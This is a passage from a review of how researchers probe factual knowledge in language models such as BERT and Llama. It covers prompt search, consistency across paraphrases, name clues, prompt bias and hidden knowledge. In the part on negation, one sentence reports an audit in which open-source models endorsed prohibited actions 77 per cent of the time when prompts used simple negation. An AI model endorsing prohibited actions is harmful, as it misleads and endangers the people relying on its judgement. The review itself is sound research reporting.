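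where the probabilities come from counts in the training facts. This scored 24.6 per cent. It learned, for instance, that an organisation with "football" in its name usually belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. Accuracy on manufacturers rose from 8.9 per cent with the most common object to 62.0 per cent with Naive Bayes.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether a prompt could learn such patterns. They replaced all of BERT's trained parameters with random numbers, which kept the network's structure but removed its facts. On a reduced version of T-REx, OptiPrompt still got 19.9 per cent of the answers right with this random network, compared with 50.8 per cent with the trained BERT-base. Nearly all the random network's right answers were the most common object of the relation, because OptiPrompt's vectors had learned to steer the output towards that object whatever the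 subject.

AutoPrompt got no right answers from the random network, but the search is also much harder on a random network. With the trained BERT-base, Shin and colleagues' prompts for six relations produce the most common object more than 95 per cent of the time. The prompt for positions that people have held includes the trigger tokens "explorers", "voting", "municipal" and "consecrated", and BERT-base answers "bishop" for every person. This prompt scores 27.2 per cent because about 27 per cent of the people in the test were bishops. LAMA's ordinary template scores 8.0 per cent on the same facts.

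Excluding the right answers from the prompt was therefore not enough. Shin and colleagues had noted that their prompts often just made the most common answer more likely.

Readable templates can have the same effect. With LAMA's template "[X] has the position of [Y]", BERT-base answers "bishop" for 9.5 per cent of the people. With LPAQA's version, "[X] has the position of a [Y]", it does so for 50.9 per cent, nearly twice the true share. Jiang and colleagues' search chose templates only by how well they did on the training facts, and a template that favours a common answer does well on them.

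In *UniArk*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) measured this tendency by hiding the subject, so that the model could not retrieve the fact. The model still gave the right object for 5.2 per cent of the facts with LAMA's templates and for 15.9 per cent with P-tuning, another method that learns vectors.

### Easy and hard facts

To estimate how much of the improvement came from such patterns, Zhong and colleagues divided the T-REx facts into easy and hard ones. A fact counted as easy if at least one of three models trained only on the training facts could predict it, and as hard otherwise. The three models were the Naive Bayes classifier, a version of BERT with all its parameters randomised before training, and a version with only its embeddings randomised.

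| Method | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Manual templates | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA, best single template | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

With BERT-base, AutoPrompt beats the manual templates by 26.7 percentage points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones, averaged over relations. OptiPrompt beats them by 34.1 points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones.

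The division also explains the 23.2-point gain from "plays at". Of the 952 facts about playing positions, 397 (41.7 per cent) are easy, which is exactly the share whose answer is "midfielder", the most common one. With LPAQA's template, BERT-base got 56.7 per cent of the easy facts right, but only 0.2 per cent of the other 555, or about one player. The new wording made BERT-base predict "midfielder" more often, and there's no sign that it uncovered knowledge of individual players' positions.

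The improvement for country of citizenship holds up much better. With "[X] is a citizen of [Y]", BERT-base got 31.9 per cent of the hard facts right, compared with none using the old template, so in this case the old template had hidden some of the model's knowledge.

Capitals are a useful check because almost no two countries or regions share one, so guessing a common answer doesn't help. Naive Bayes scored 0.3 per cent on the two capital relations. The manual templates scored 68.0 per cent, AutoPrompt 58.0 and OptiPrompt 59.6, so searching for better prompts made the results worse. Zhong and colleagues suggest that few prompts work well for capitals and that these are hard to find by search.

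The easy and hard groups don't separate guesses from knowledge. BERT-base may well have learned some of the easy facts, such as that Porsche makes the Porsche Cayenne. And a hard fact, which three particular models couldn't predict, may still follow a pattern that a fourth could find. Subtracting the random network's 19.9 per cent from OptiPrompt's score may not remove all the guesses either, because a trained network may give the vectors better ways to exploit the training facts.

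Qin and Eisner ran a stricter test in which none of the right answers appeared in the training facts, so a prompt could not gain from favouring common training answers. Learned vectors still helped somewhat, but less than before.

The lower-bound claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. LAMA's manual templates miss some facts that BERT-base can supply, as the citizenship example and OptiPrompt's lead on the hard facts indicate, but it is unclear how many. OptiPrompt's 48.6 per cent is not a lower bound on what BERT-base knows, because some of the right answers come from the prompt. Youssef and colleagues reached a similar view in their 2023 survey and recommend that testers take into account how often each answer occurs in the test and what text the model learned from.

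### The same fact in different words

Searching for the best wording doesn't show whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel to test this. ParaRel contains 328 templates for 38 T-REx relations, almost nine per relation on average.

They started with LAMA's templates, added the LPAQA templates that were true paraphrases, then added more from Wikipedia and some of their own. Graduate students checked a sample of template pairs and agreed that 95.5 per cent had the same meaning.

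For each relation, the model could choose only among the objects recorded for that relation, which makes the test easier than LAMA. Elazar and colleagues measured consistency on 31 relations in which each subject has only one object, so two different answers can't normally both be right. If relation $r$ has $n$ templates and a set $D_r$ of subject–object pairs, its consistency is

$$\frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(s,o) \in D_r} \frac{\text{pairs of templates that give the same answer for } s}{n(n-1)/2}$$

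A consistent answer doesn't have to be right. Elazar and colleagues show three templates for the maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss. BERT-large answered "Nissan" to "is produced by", but "Renault" to "is created by" and ", created by". One of the three pairs of templates gets matching answers, so the consistency is one third. For the birthplace of the Dutch politician Adriaan Pauw, BERT-large gave Amsterdam, Madagascar and Luxembourg, so the consistency is zero. It named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger all three times, so the consistency is perfect even though the answer is wrong.

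| Model | Right with LAMA's template | Right with at least one template | Right with every template | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 23.1 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 100.0 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 63.0 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 65.7 | 29.5 | 61.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 60.1 | 22.5 | 56.3 |

All figures are percentages. RoBERTa-large is a later model of the same type as BERT, trained on more text. Elazar and colleagues suspect that it did worse because Wikipedia made up a smaller share of that text.

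BERT-large "knows" 65.7 per cent of the facts if one successful wording is enough, and 29.5 per cent if every wording has to work. The 2019 definition of knowledge doesn't settle which measure to use. The lower-bound argument supports the first, but the second matters more to someone who relies on the model for facts and can't tell which wording will succeed. The majority baseline is not far behind on the second measure, at 23.1 per cent.

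Consistency varied widely between relations. BERT-large reached 92 per cent for "capital of" but 44 per cent for "owned by". It was also more consistent on facts that it got right with at least one template (65.2 per cent) than on the rest (48.1 per cent), as one would expect if at least some of the right answers reflect stored facts. Yet even when two templates shared their main words and grammatical structure, and differed only in things like tense or word order, BERT-large gave the same answer 78.7 per cent of the time.

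Elazar and colleagues then trained BERT-base, using only three relations, to give similar probabilities for different templates of the same relation. The training also helped on 25 other relations, where consistency rose from 58.2 to 64.0 per cent and the share of facts that BERT-base got right with every template rose from 27.3 to 33.2 per cent. More than a third of the pairs of templates still produced different answers.

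### Wording effects in newer models

Much larger models are still sensitive to wording. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, cite Brittlebench, a 2026 benchmark in which changes to the prompt that kept its meaning lowered the accuracy of leading models by up to 12 per cent. They themselves study the wording of the answers in multiple-choice tests. In these tests, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each answer option after the question, and the most probable option counts as the model's choice.

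The researchers trained two models with about a billion parameters each. One learned from English text and the other from the same text after a program had translated it into Spanish and back, so both saw essentially the same information in different words. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the first model scored 72.3 per cent and the second 70.0. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a short description, they scored 44.5 and 40.1 per cent.

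To remove the effect of wording, Janeiro and colleagues developed a method called ParaEval. Another language model writes five paraphrases of every answer option, both right and wrong. If $a_i^{(0)}$ is the original wording of option $i$, and $a_i^{(1)}, \dots, a_i^{(5)}$ are the paraphrases, then the option's score for question $q$ is

$$\hat{s}_i = \max_j \log P(a_i^{(j)} \mid q)$$

The option with the highest score is the model's answer. With ParaEval, the gap between the two models shrank from 2.3 to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy. On HellaSwag, the first model had led by 4.4 points, but with ParaEval the second led by 1.3.

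In one question about the hardness of minerals, the right option was "Talc is softer than diamonds", but the first model gave a higher score to "Diamonds have sharp edges". When the right option could also appear as "Diamond is harder than talc", the model chose it. On other questions, rewording made a correct answer wrong. The model had correctly chosen "They slow down" over "They speed up", but it scored "Their speed increases" slightly above "Their speed decreases".

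On ARC-Easy, 102 answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong, so accuracy fell to 70.4 per cent. Choosing the best wording for each option doesn't automatically raise accuracy, because the wrong options benefit too.

Janeiro and colleagues also tested four open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. The table shows their percentage accuracy on the English version of ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions.

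| Model | Original wording | Best wording of every option | Best wording of the right option only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.4 | 57.9 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.8 | 66.2 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.2 | 66.5 | 72.4 |
| Nemotron-3-120B | 66.5 | 67.1 | 73.5 |

The four models tested are not the strongest of 2026, so the results may not hold for those that are. In all four, improving only the right option raises accuracy by 6 to 9 points, but the gain nearly disappears when the wrong options are improved in the same way. LPAQA's oracle score of about 50 per cent has a similar bias, since it counts every template that produces the right answer and ignores those that produce a wrong one.

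## Is a correct top answer recalled or guessed?

A model can give the correct top answer without having learned the fact. BERT can guess it from a clue in the subject's name, a preference that the prompt creates for any subject, or an association between two words. From 2019 on, researchers removed or altered these cues one at a time. Their results suggest that guessing accounts for a sizeable part of BERT's score, but don't reliably show how many answers were guesses.

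### Clues in the subject's name

BERT-base correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gives Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, who were also French-speaking actors. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, concluded from such cases that BERT often bases its answer on how a name looks. This works well on LAMA because people with Italian-sounding names often speak Italian.

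To measure the effect, they made LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names") by deleting facts with helpful names from T-REx and Google-RE. Their first filter deleted a fact if the answer was part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This removed 12 per cent of all facts and 81 per cent of those about manufacturers.

The second filter applies to seven relations about people, such as native language and place of birth. To check the fact that Jean Marais's native language is French, it gives BERT the prompt "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", then the same prompt with "Marais". If "French" is among the top three answers to either prompt, the filter deletes the fact.

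Zhong and colleagues report that BERT-base's score on T-REx falls from 31.1 to 21.8 per cent after both filters. The majority baseline scores 23.8 per cent on the remaining facts, so BERT-base does worse than a method that ignores the subject. *CoLAKE* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2020) reports similar falls with a smaller vocabulary, from 32.5 to 23.3 per cent for BERT-base and from 24.7 to 17.0 per cent for RoBERTa-base.

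Another experiment by Poerner and colleagues makes it unlikely that the main explanation is that the remaining facts are harder. They replaced the subject's name with a list of numbers that a separate program had learned from Wikipedia's text and links. This gave BERT information about the subject without the spelling of the name, except for about 6 per cent of facts, for which no such list existed.

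| Relation | Facts kept | BERT-base with names: all facts | Facts kept only | BERT-base with Wikipedia vectors: all facts | Facts kept only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 191 of 982 | 85.6 | 31.4 | 41.6 | 42.9 |
| Named after | 160 of 645 | 61.6 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Native language | 415 of 977 | 72.2 | 45.8 | 85.8 | 81.9 |
| Place of birth (T-REx) | 728 of 944 | 21.1 | 9.8 | 26.4 | 20.3 |
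| Capital of | 218 of 234 | 73.9 | 74.8 | 41.5 | 42.2 |
| All T-REx and Google-RE relations | – | 29.2 | 20.2 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

Overall, BERT-base's score fell by 9.0 percentage points when it could see the names and only 0.9 when it could not, so most of the fall comes from losing helpful names. Places of birth are a partial exception. Their score also fell by 6 points with the Wikipedia vectors, so the remaining birthplace facts seem to be harder.

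However, like the division into easy and hard facts, the filters don't separate guesses from knowledge. BERT may have recalled its answer for Jean Marais even though it could have guessed it from the name. The difference between 31.1 and 21.8 per cent therefore doesn't measure the share of facts that BERT-base guessed.

### Answers that the prompt makes likely

To test how far BERT-large relies on common answers, Cao and colleagues used WIKI-UNI, their comparison set of about 70,000 facts with evenly spread answers. BERT-large scored 30.36 per cent on T-REx but 16.47 per cent on WIKI-UNI.

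BERT-large gave much the same answers on both sets. On average, its five most frequent predictions for a relation made up 57.9 per cent of its answers on T-REx and 52.2 per cent on WIKI-UNI, even though the five most common correct answers on WIKI-UNI cover only 7.8 per cent of the facts.

To find out where these preferences came from, Cao and colleagues hid the subject as well as the object. They gave BERT-large prompts such as "___ was born in ___" and read the probabilities at the second blank. Without a subject, any preference for one city over another must come from the template. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities correlated above 0.6 with the model's predictions for the real subjects in WIKI-UNI (a correlation of 1 is a perfect match). Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", in which the template largely determines the answer and the subject has a moderate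 influence.

They then compared the subject-masked predictions with how often each answer occurs in the test, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. It becomes large if $P$ gives a high probability to answers that are very rare under $Q$.

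Prompts with a smaller divergence scored higher on T-REx. LAMA's manual templates had an average divergence of 12.27 and scored 30.36 per cent. The mined templates of Jiang and colleagues had a divergence of 10.40 and scored 39.49 per cent, and AutoPrompt's had 10.27 and scored 40.36 per cent.

For example, when BERT-large was tested on where people had worked, it scored 11.01 per cent with LAMA's template, "[X] used to work in [Y]", and the divergence was 19.07. With "[X] was born in [Y]", which asks for a different fact, the score rose to 40.25 per cent and the divergence fell to 2.21. Cao and colleagues conclude that the "better" template merely fits the distribution of answers in the test.

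But a template can also have a large divergence because it doesn't make clear what kind of answer it needs. "Used to work in" can lead to "advertising" as easily as to "Paris", whereas "was born in" usually leads to a place or a date. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers kept "used to work in" and put ten example facts before the prompt. The share of answers that were cities rose by 70.55 points, and accuracy rose by 26.10 points to about 37 per cent. Most of the advantage of "was born in" may therefore come from making clear that the answer is a city, rather than from favouring the right cities.

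The lower score on WIKI-UNI may also reflect facts that BERT had less chance to learn. Cao and colleagues sampled them from Wikidata, while the T-REx facts all came with a matching Wikipedia sentence. A model that doesn't know a subject has to rely mostly on the template. But BERT-large still beats the majority baseline by about 15 points on WIKI-UNI, where the baseline would score only about 1.7 per cent, and by about 8 points on T-REx, so the subject must matter for many of its right answers.

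### Association without the relation

Even if the answer depends on the subject, the model may have learned only that two words are associated, not how they are related. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested this by adding "not" or a similar word to LAMA's prompts. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". If the published logarithms are natural, the probabilities were about 61 and 74 per cent respectively.

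Adding "not" to the template left BERT-large's top answer unchanged for 45.0 per cent of the many-to-one facts in T-REx and 54.2 per cent of the many-to-many facts. For one version of ELMo, the figures were 89.4 and 80.5 per cent. BERT-large did better on capitals, where it repeated only 22.7 per cent of its answers. It often completed "The capital of [X] is not" sensibly, with words such as "known" or "listed".

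When a model gives the same answer to a prompt and its negation, the second answer isn't always an error, because if the first was wrong, the negated statement is true. In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) counted only the cases in which the top answer to the negated prompt was the recorded object. BERT-base gave that object for 21.4 per cent of the negated T-REx prompts.

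They then trained BERT-base on pairs of sentences from Wikipedia, one true and one negated, such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___". If $p$ is the probability of the word that would contradict the first sentence, here "soul", the training minimises

$$L = -\log(1 - p)$$

which is small only when $p$ is small. On other pairs, in which the second sentence just repeated the first, the training kept the model's predictions close to the original ones. The error rate on negated T-REx prompts fell from 21.4 to 11.9 per cent, while accuracy on the ordinary prompts barely changed (29.1 and 29.3 per cent). BERT can thus get better at negation without getting more or fewer facts right. Its trouble with "not" is a weakness in handling language, and it is only indirect evidence that the answers to ordinary prompts are guesses.

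Newer models still have difficulty with negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy on the same content differs greatly depending on whether the negation is a prefix or the word "not". It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026) in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77 per cent of the time when simple negation was used. Both studies test reasoning or judgement rather than memory for facts.

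Kassner and Schütze's other test put a misleading word before the prompt. They called this word a "misprime", after psychology experiments in which one word influences the response to the next. They used only facts that BERT-large had got right. The table shows how many of these it then got wrong on the many-to-one relations in T-REx.

| Text before "Munich is located in ___" | How the researchers chose the word | Right answers lost |
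|---|---|---|
| "Dinosaurs?" | at random | 22.1% |
| "Somalia?" | a right answer for another subject | 48.3% |
| "Prussia?" | a wrong answer that BERT-large had ranked highly | 59.9% |
| "Prussia?" and 20 neutral sentences | as in the row above | 41.2% |

For places of birth in Google-RE, putting a highly ranked wrong answer before the template eliminated 99.5 per cent of the correct answers. For example, BERT-large at first gave Moscow, the correct birthplace of Anatoly Alexine, a probability of about 30 per cent and Kiev about 20 per cent. With "Kiev?" before the template, it gave Kiev almost all the probability. The loss for capitals was again smaller, at 30.1 per cent.

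Such a result shows that the model's preference was weak, but a weak preference can still come from something it has learned. The loss also depends on how the distracting text is presented. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) preceded each prompt with a Wikipedia passage about a different subject with a different answer. BERT-large's average score fell by 12.4 points when they ran the passage and prompt together, but by only 0.5 when they separated them with BERT's own markers. They suggest that BERT can ignore an unrelated passage because its training included judging whether one passage follows another.

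Distracting words affect newer models too. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that models give a higher probability to any token that appeared earlier in the prompt, even one chosen at random, an effect it calls "contextual entrainment". If "Bananas are yellow" comes before "Greece is located in ___", "yellow" becomes more probable, but "Europe" can still rank first. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures separately how much a sentence raises its own probability and how much it changes the probability of other responses, including the right one.

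Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, tested how well association works with no relation at all. They used fastText, an older method that gives each token one fixed list of numbers, or vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. If $e_s$ is the vector for the subject and $e_c$ the vector for a candidate answer, the method picks

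$$\hat{o} = \underset{c}{\arg\max}\; \frac{e_s \cdot e_c}{\lVert e_s \rVert \, \lVert e_c \rVert}$$

The fastText answer is the candidate whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the subject's. For "Paris is the capital of ___", fastText picks the country closest to "Paris". The candidates were the objects recorded for the relation, and BERT had to choose from the same list.

With a vocabulary of a million tokens, fastText scored 41.2 per cent on T-REx and BERT-base scored 39.6. fastText's lead did not depend on common answers. Without the facts whose answer is the most common object of their relation, its score rose to 42.5 per cent and BERT-base's fell to 35.7. fastText also led on LAMA-UHN, by 33.4 to 30.7 per cent.

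The comparison favours fastText in two ways. The list of candidates supplies much of the information in the relation, since nothing else restricts fastText's answers to countries. The large vocabulary also helps, as fastText scored only 26.9 per cent with BERT's own 30,000 tokens.

Still, the result shows that a high score doesn't require a model to represent the relation. Dante was born in Florence and died in Ravenna, but fastText cannot give both answers if both cities are on both lists, because it always picks the one closest to "Dante". Its answers are more than blind guesses, though, because it has learned from Wikipedia that Paris and France belong together. That is information about the subject, but not the full fact in the triple.

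### Why examples and added context help

Testers can often raise a model's score by putting text before the prompt. In a 2020 study, Petroni and colleagues gave BERT-large several kinds of passages and measured its accuracy on T-REx.

| Text before the prompt | T-REx (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.3 |
| Passage about a different subject | 31.8 |
| Text that another language model wrote for the question | 31.1 |
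| First paragraph that a search program found | 43.1 |
| Wikipedia passage that comes with the fact in LAMA | 62.6 |

On dates of birth, the passages from LAMA raised BERT-large's score from 1.4 to 98.1 per cent. The model had memorized hardly any of these dates but could copy them from the text. Most of the gain from the search program also came from paragraphs that contained the answer. These paragraphs improved 14.0 per cent of all T-REx answers and worsened 2.4 per cent, while paragraphs without the answer improved 3.2 per cent and worsened 3.9 per cent.

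Cao and colleagues repeated the search experiment and found the same pattern. The answer appeared in 45.3 per cent of the paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 34.8 to 64.1 per cent for those facts and fell from 25.4 to 23.3 per cent for the rest.

They then blanked out the answer wherever it appeared in a paragraph. BERT-large could fill in about 60 per cent of these blanks from the surrounding text. The altered paragraph still raised accuracy by 21.2 points for those facts, and by 7.0 points for the others. The researchers call this implicit answer leakage, since the rest of the paragraph still reveals the answer.

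*BERT-kNN* (2020) combines BERT with a search of Wikipedia and gains about 10 points on LAMA. BERT was trained on Wikipedia but fails to recall facts that the search finds there, so the paper concludes that BERT mainly guesses. The gain is good evidence that BERT lacks many of these facts, but it doesn't show how BERT arrived at the answers it got right.

Example facts can improve a model's score. For instance, a tester can write "Obama was born in Hawaii" before asking where Steve Jobs was born. When Cao and colleagues put ten such examples before each prompt, none of which contained the right answer, BERT-large's score rose from 30.36 to 36.23 per cent. The examples changed 11.8 per cent of the answers from wrong to right and 5.9 per cent from right to wrong.

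To see what the examples contributed, the researchers identified the type of answer each relation requires, such as a city or a religion, and ranked the right answer only against candidates of that type. With the examples, its rank improved for 33.1 per cent of the facts, stayed the same for 35.5 per cent and worsened for 31.5 per cent, which is close to what chance would produce. The examples helped BERT-large give the right type of answer but barely helped it choose the right answer within that type.

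*Llama See, Llama Do* reports a similar case in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024. The model completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of ___" with words such as "love" and "football". When the researchers added other text before the prompt, its top answers were "Spanish", "Spain" and the first part of "Castilian". The added text was meant to distract the model, but it made clear that the prompt was asking for a language.

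Guidance about the type of answer expected makes the test fairer, because a model that answers "love" may still know what language Argentinians speak. If the prompt leaks the answer, a high score is useless as a measure of memory, although a model that reads well is valuable in a product that searches for documents first.

### Correcting for the prompt

If the template pushes a model towards certain answers, a tester can measure the push and subtract it. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, did this with the subject-masked prompt. Let $h(s,t)$ be the list of numbers that the model computes at the blank for subject $s$ and template $t$, just before it scores the tokens. If $h(\cdot,t)$ is the same list with the subject masked, the corrected list is

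$$\tilde{h} = h(s,t) - h(\cdot,t)$$

The model then scores the candidates from $\tilde{h}$. Because it gets each raw score by multiplying this list by a row of a table, the subtraction carries over to the scores. Apart from a fixed offset that some models add for each token, the result is the same as ranking the candidates by

$$\frac{p(o \mid s, t)}{p(o \mid t)}$$

The corrected top answer is the candidate whose probability rises by the largest factor when the model sees the subject. For "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion", BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90 per cent when the subject is masked. Suppose that naming the Albanians lowers this to 60 per cent and raises "Muslim" from 3 to 30 per cent. "Muslim" would then be the corrected answer because its probability rose tenfold, even though "Christian" would still be more probable. In practice, the correction did change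 BERT-base's answer for the Albanians from "Christian" to "Muslim", the recorded answer. It also changed the answer for the ice hockey player Vladislav Tretiak from "midfielder" to "goaltender", which is correct.

Xu and colleagues let the models choose only from candidates of the right type, so the models score higher than they do in LAMA's ordinary test.

| Model and prompts | T-REx before | T-REx after | WIKI-UNI before | WIKI-UNI after |
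|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, manual | 37.1 | 32.4 | 20.0 | 24.2 |
| BERT-base, OptiPrompt | 49.7 | 34.1 | 23.1 | 25.7 |
| BERT-large, manual | 38.7 | 32.2 | 22.6 | 26.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, manual | 51.9 | 48.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |

Correcting for prompt bias lowers scores on T-REx, where common answers are often right, and raises them on WIKI-UNI, where they aren't. T-REx scores fall most for OptiPrompt, whose vectors had been fitted to training facts. Prompt bias can therefore both inflate a model's score and hide what it has learned. When the researchers removed the T-REx facts whose answers were among the 32 that the prompt favoured most, the correction raised accuracy there too, by up to 10.8 percentage points.

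Xu and colleagues attribute the losses on T-REx to the removal of lucky answers. Some of the lost answers probably were lucky, but the formula penalises any answer that the template already favours, even if the model knows it. If the model has learned that a footballer is a midfielder, "midfielder" may still rank below a rarer position whose probability rose by a larger factor. A corrected score therefore doesn't measure how many facts the model knows either.

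With the manual prompts, the answer a template favours can explain only a small part of BERT-base's score on T-REx. Always giving that answer would score 5.2 per cent, while the model scored 37.1 per cent. With OptiPrompt, always giving the favoured answer would score 16.5 per cent.

Meta's Llama 2 7B (2023) depends less on these cues than BERT-base does. With the manual prompts, the correction lowered its T-REx score by 3.5 points, compared with 4.7 for BERT-base. Without the correction, it scored 46.7 per cent on LAMA-UHN, 5.2 points lower than on T-REx, while BERT-base lost about 10 points. However, the name filter deletes facts based on BERT's associations, so Llama 2 may still be using cues that the filter missed.

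### Informed guesses

Guessing from a name also requires knowledge. A model that predicts that Ceccaldi speaks Italian has learned something true about Italian surnames, and the guess would be right for most people with such names. Kassner and Schütze distinguish "informed" guesses, which draw on the training text, from "random" ones, which are made without evidence. They found that models' outputs don't reliably show which kind of guess was made.

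In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find clear examples of recalled and guessed answers. They studied GPT-2 XL, a left-to-right model from 2019, and two versions of Llama 2. They count an answer as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt, and as guesswork if it has the right type but fails this test.

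To collect answers that rest on general patterns, the researchers invented people and asked the models about them. No model can have memorised a fact about someone who doesn't exist. They found 1,868 invented cases in which GPT-2 XL gave a confident answer of the right type, and 2,062 for the larger Llama 2 13B. A model can therefore give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question without having memorised the fact, because a Korean-sounding name suggests Korea however the question is worded.

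Saynova and colleagues counted an answer as recalled only if it was correct, confident and about a real subject, with no obvious clue in the subject's name or the prompt. The subject also had to be well known, measured by views of its Wikipedia page, because models are more likely to have memorised facts about popular subjects.

Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 facts from the 2022 collection CounterFact. Other researchers had used these facts to study how models recall information. GPT-2 XL answers all of them correctly, but Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on general patterns. They also judged that the model was unlikely to have memorised 365 of the facts, because their subjects were too obscure. As with LAMA-UHN, a clue in the prompt doesn't prove that the model used it.

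Recall and guessing also looked different inside the models. The researchers disrupted each model's processing of the subject, then restored parts of the computation one at a time to see which brought the answer back. For recalled facts, the middle layers mattered most, as earlier work had found. For guesses and answers from general patterns, late layers at the last word of the prompt were critical. This supports treating recall and guessing as different processes, at least in clear cases. The method deliberately leaves out doubtful cases, and it yielded only 191 recalled facts for GPT-2 XL and 601 for the larger Llama 2.

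## Does a wrong top answer mean the fact is missing?

A model may give a wrong top answer because it never learned the fact, because it stored the fact but fails to retrieve it with this prompt, or because it retrieves the fact but gives another answer a slightly higher probability. P@1 is 0 in all three cases. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many wrong answers concern facts the model has stored, but showing that a particular fact is absent is much harder.

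### The right answer further down the list

Petroni and colleagues also calculated how often the right object ranked near the top of a model's predictions. BERT-large ranked it first for 32.3 per cent of the T-REx facts, but BERT placed it in the top ten for around 60 per cent and in the top hundred for 80 per cent.

Some of the misses were narrow. For the owner of the broadcaster Border TV, BERT-large gave "Sky" a probability of about 4.5 per cent and the recorded answer, "ITV", about 3.7 per cent (again assuming natural logarithms). In other cases the right object was well down the list. For the developer of JDK, a set of programming tools from Oracle, the top five answers were IBM, Intel, Microsoft, HP and Nokia.

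All these wrong answers are companies, and Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large's wrong answers were usually of the right type. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the fact. A model that has learned only that companies develop software will rank famous companies high for any product, and the right one will often be among them.

Cao and colleagues found that a fixed list of a relation's five most common objects would include the right answer for 48 per cent of T-REx facts on average, whatever the subject. BERT's top ten answers included it for 60 per cent, although the fixed list has the advantage of being drawn from the test answers. Finding the right answer in BERT's top hundred is even weaker evidence that the model contains the fact, because a relation has only 151 different objects on average.

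Petroni and colleagues also found that BERT-large's accuracy rose with how often the object appeared in its training text, but not with how often the subject did. If right answers came mainly from what BERT had read about each subject, accuracy would probably rise with the subject's mentions too.

### Comparing right answers with plausible wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge by the order in which a model ranks many candidate answers. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of right answers, including different wordings, and $W$ a set of wrong answers of the same type. If $S(q,a)$ is the score that answer $a$ receives, the model's knowledge is

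$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

This is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. It is 1 if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the order is random. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording per question.

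The result depends on where the scores come from. "External" scores use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it. Their "internal" score comes from a small classifier applied to the model's activations. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher $K$ than every external one.

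The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they collected the answer the model gives by choosing the most probable token at every step, then sampled 1,000 more. On average, the recorded answer was missing from the collected answers for 64 per cent of the questions, so the researchers added it by hand. Another language model marked each answer as right or wrong.

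Gemma's scores for the maker of the Volvo B58 show how the measure works. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Volvo Buses** | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Volvo** | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
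| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The right answers are in bold. The internal score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, although it gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50 per cent chance of being right. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

The internal score gave a higher $K$ than the best external score for all three models on all four relations. The average relative advantage was 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 56 per cent of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. In 9 per cent of the questions, the internal score ranked the recorded answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated that answer.

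Luck can't explain many of these cases. On the spouse questions, the models produced more than 200 different answers per question on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

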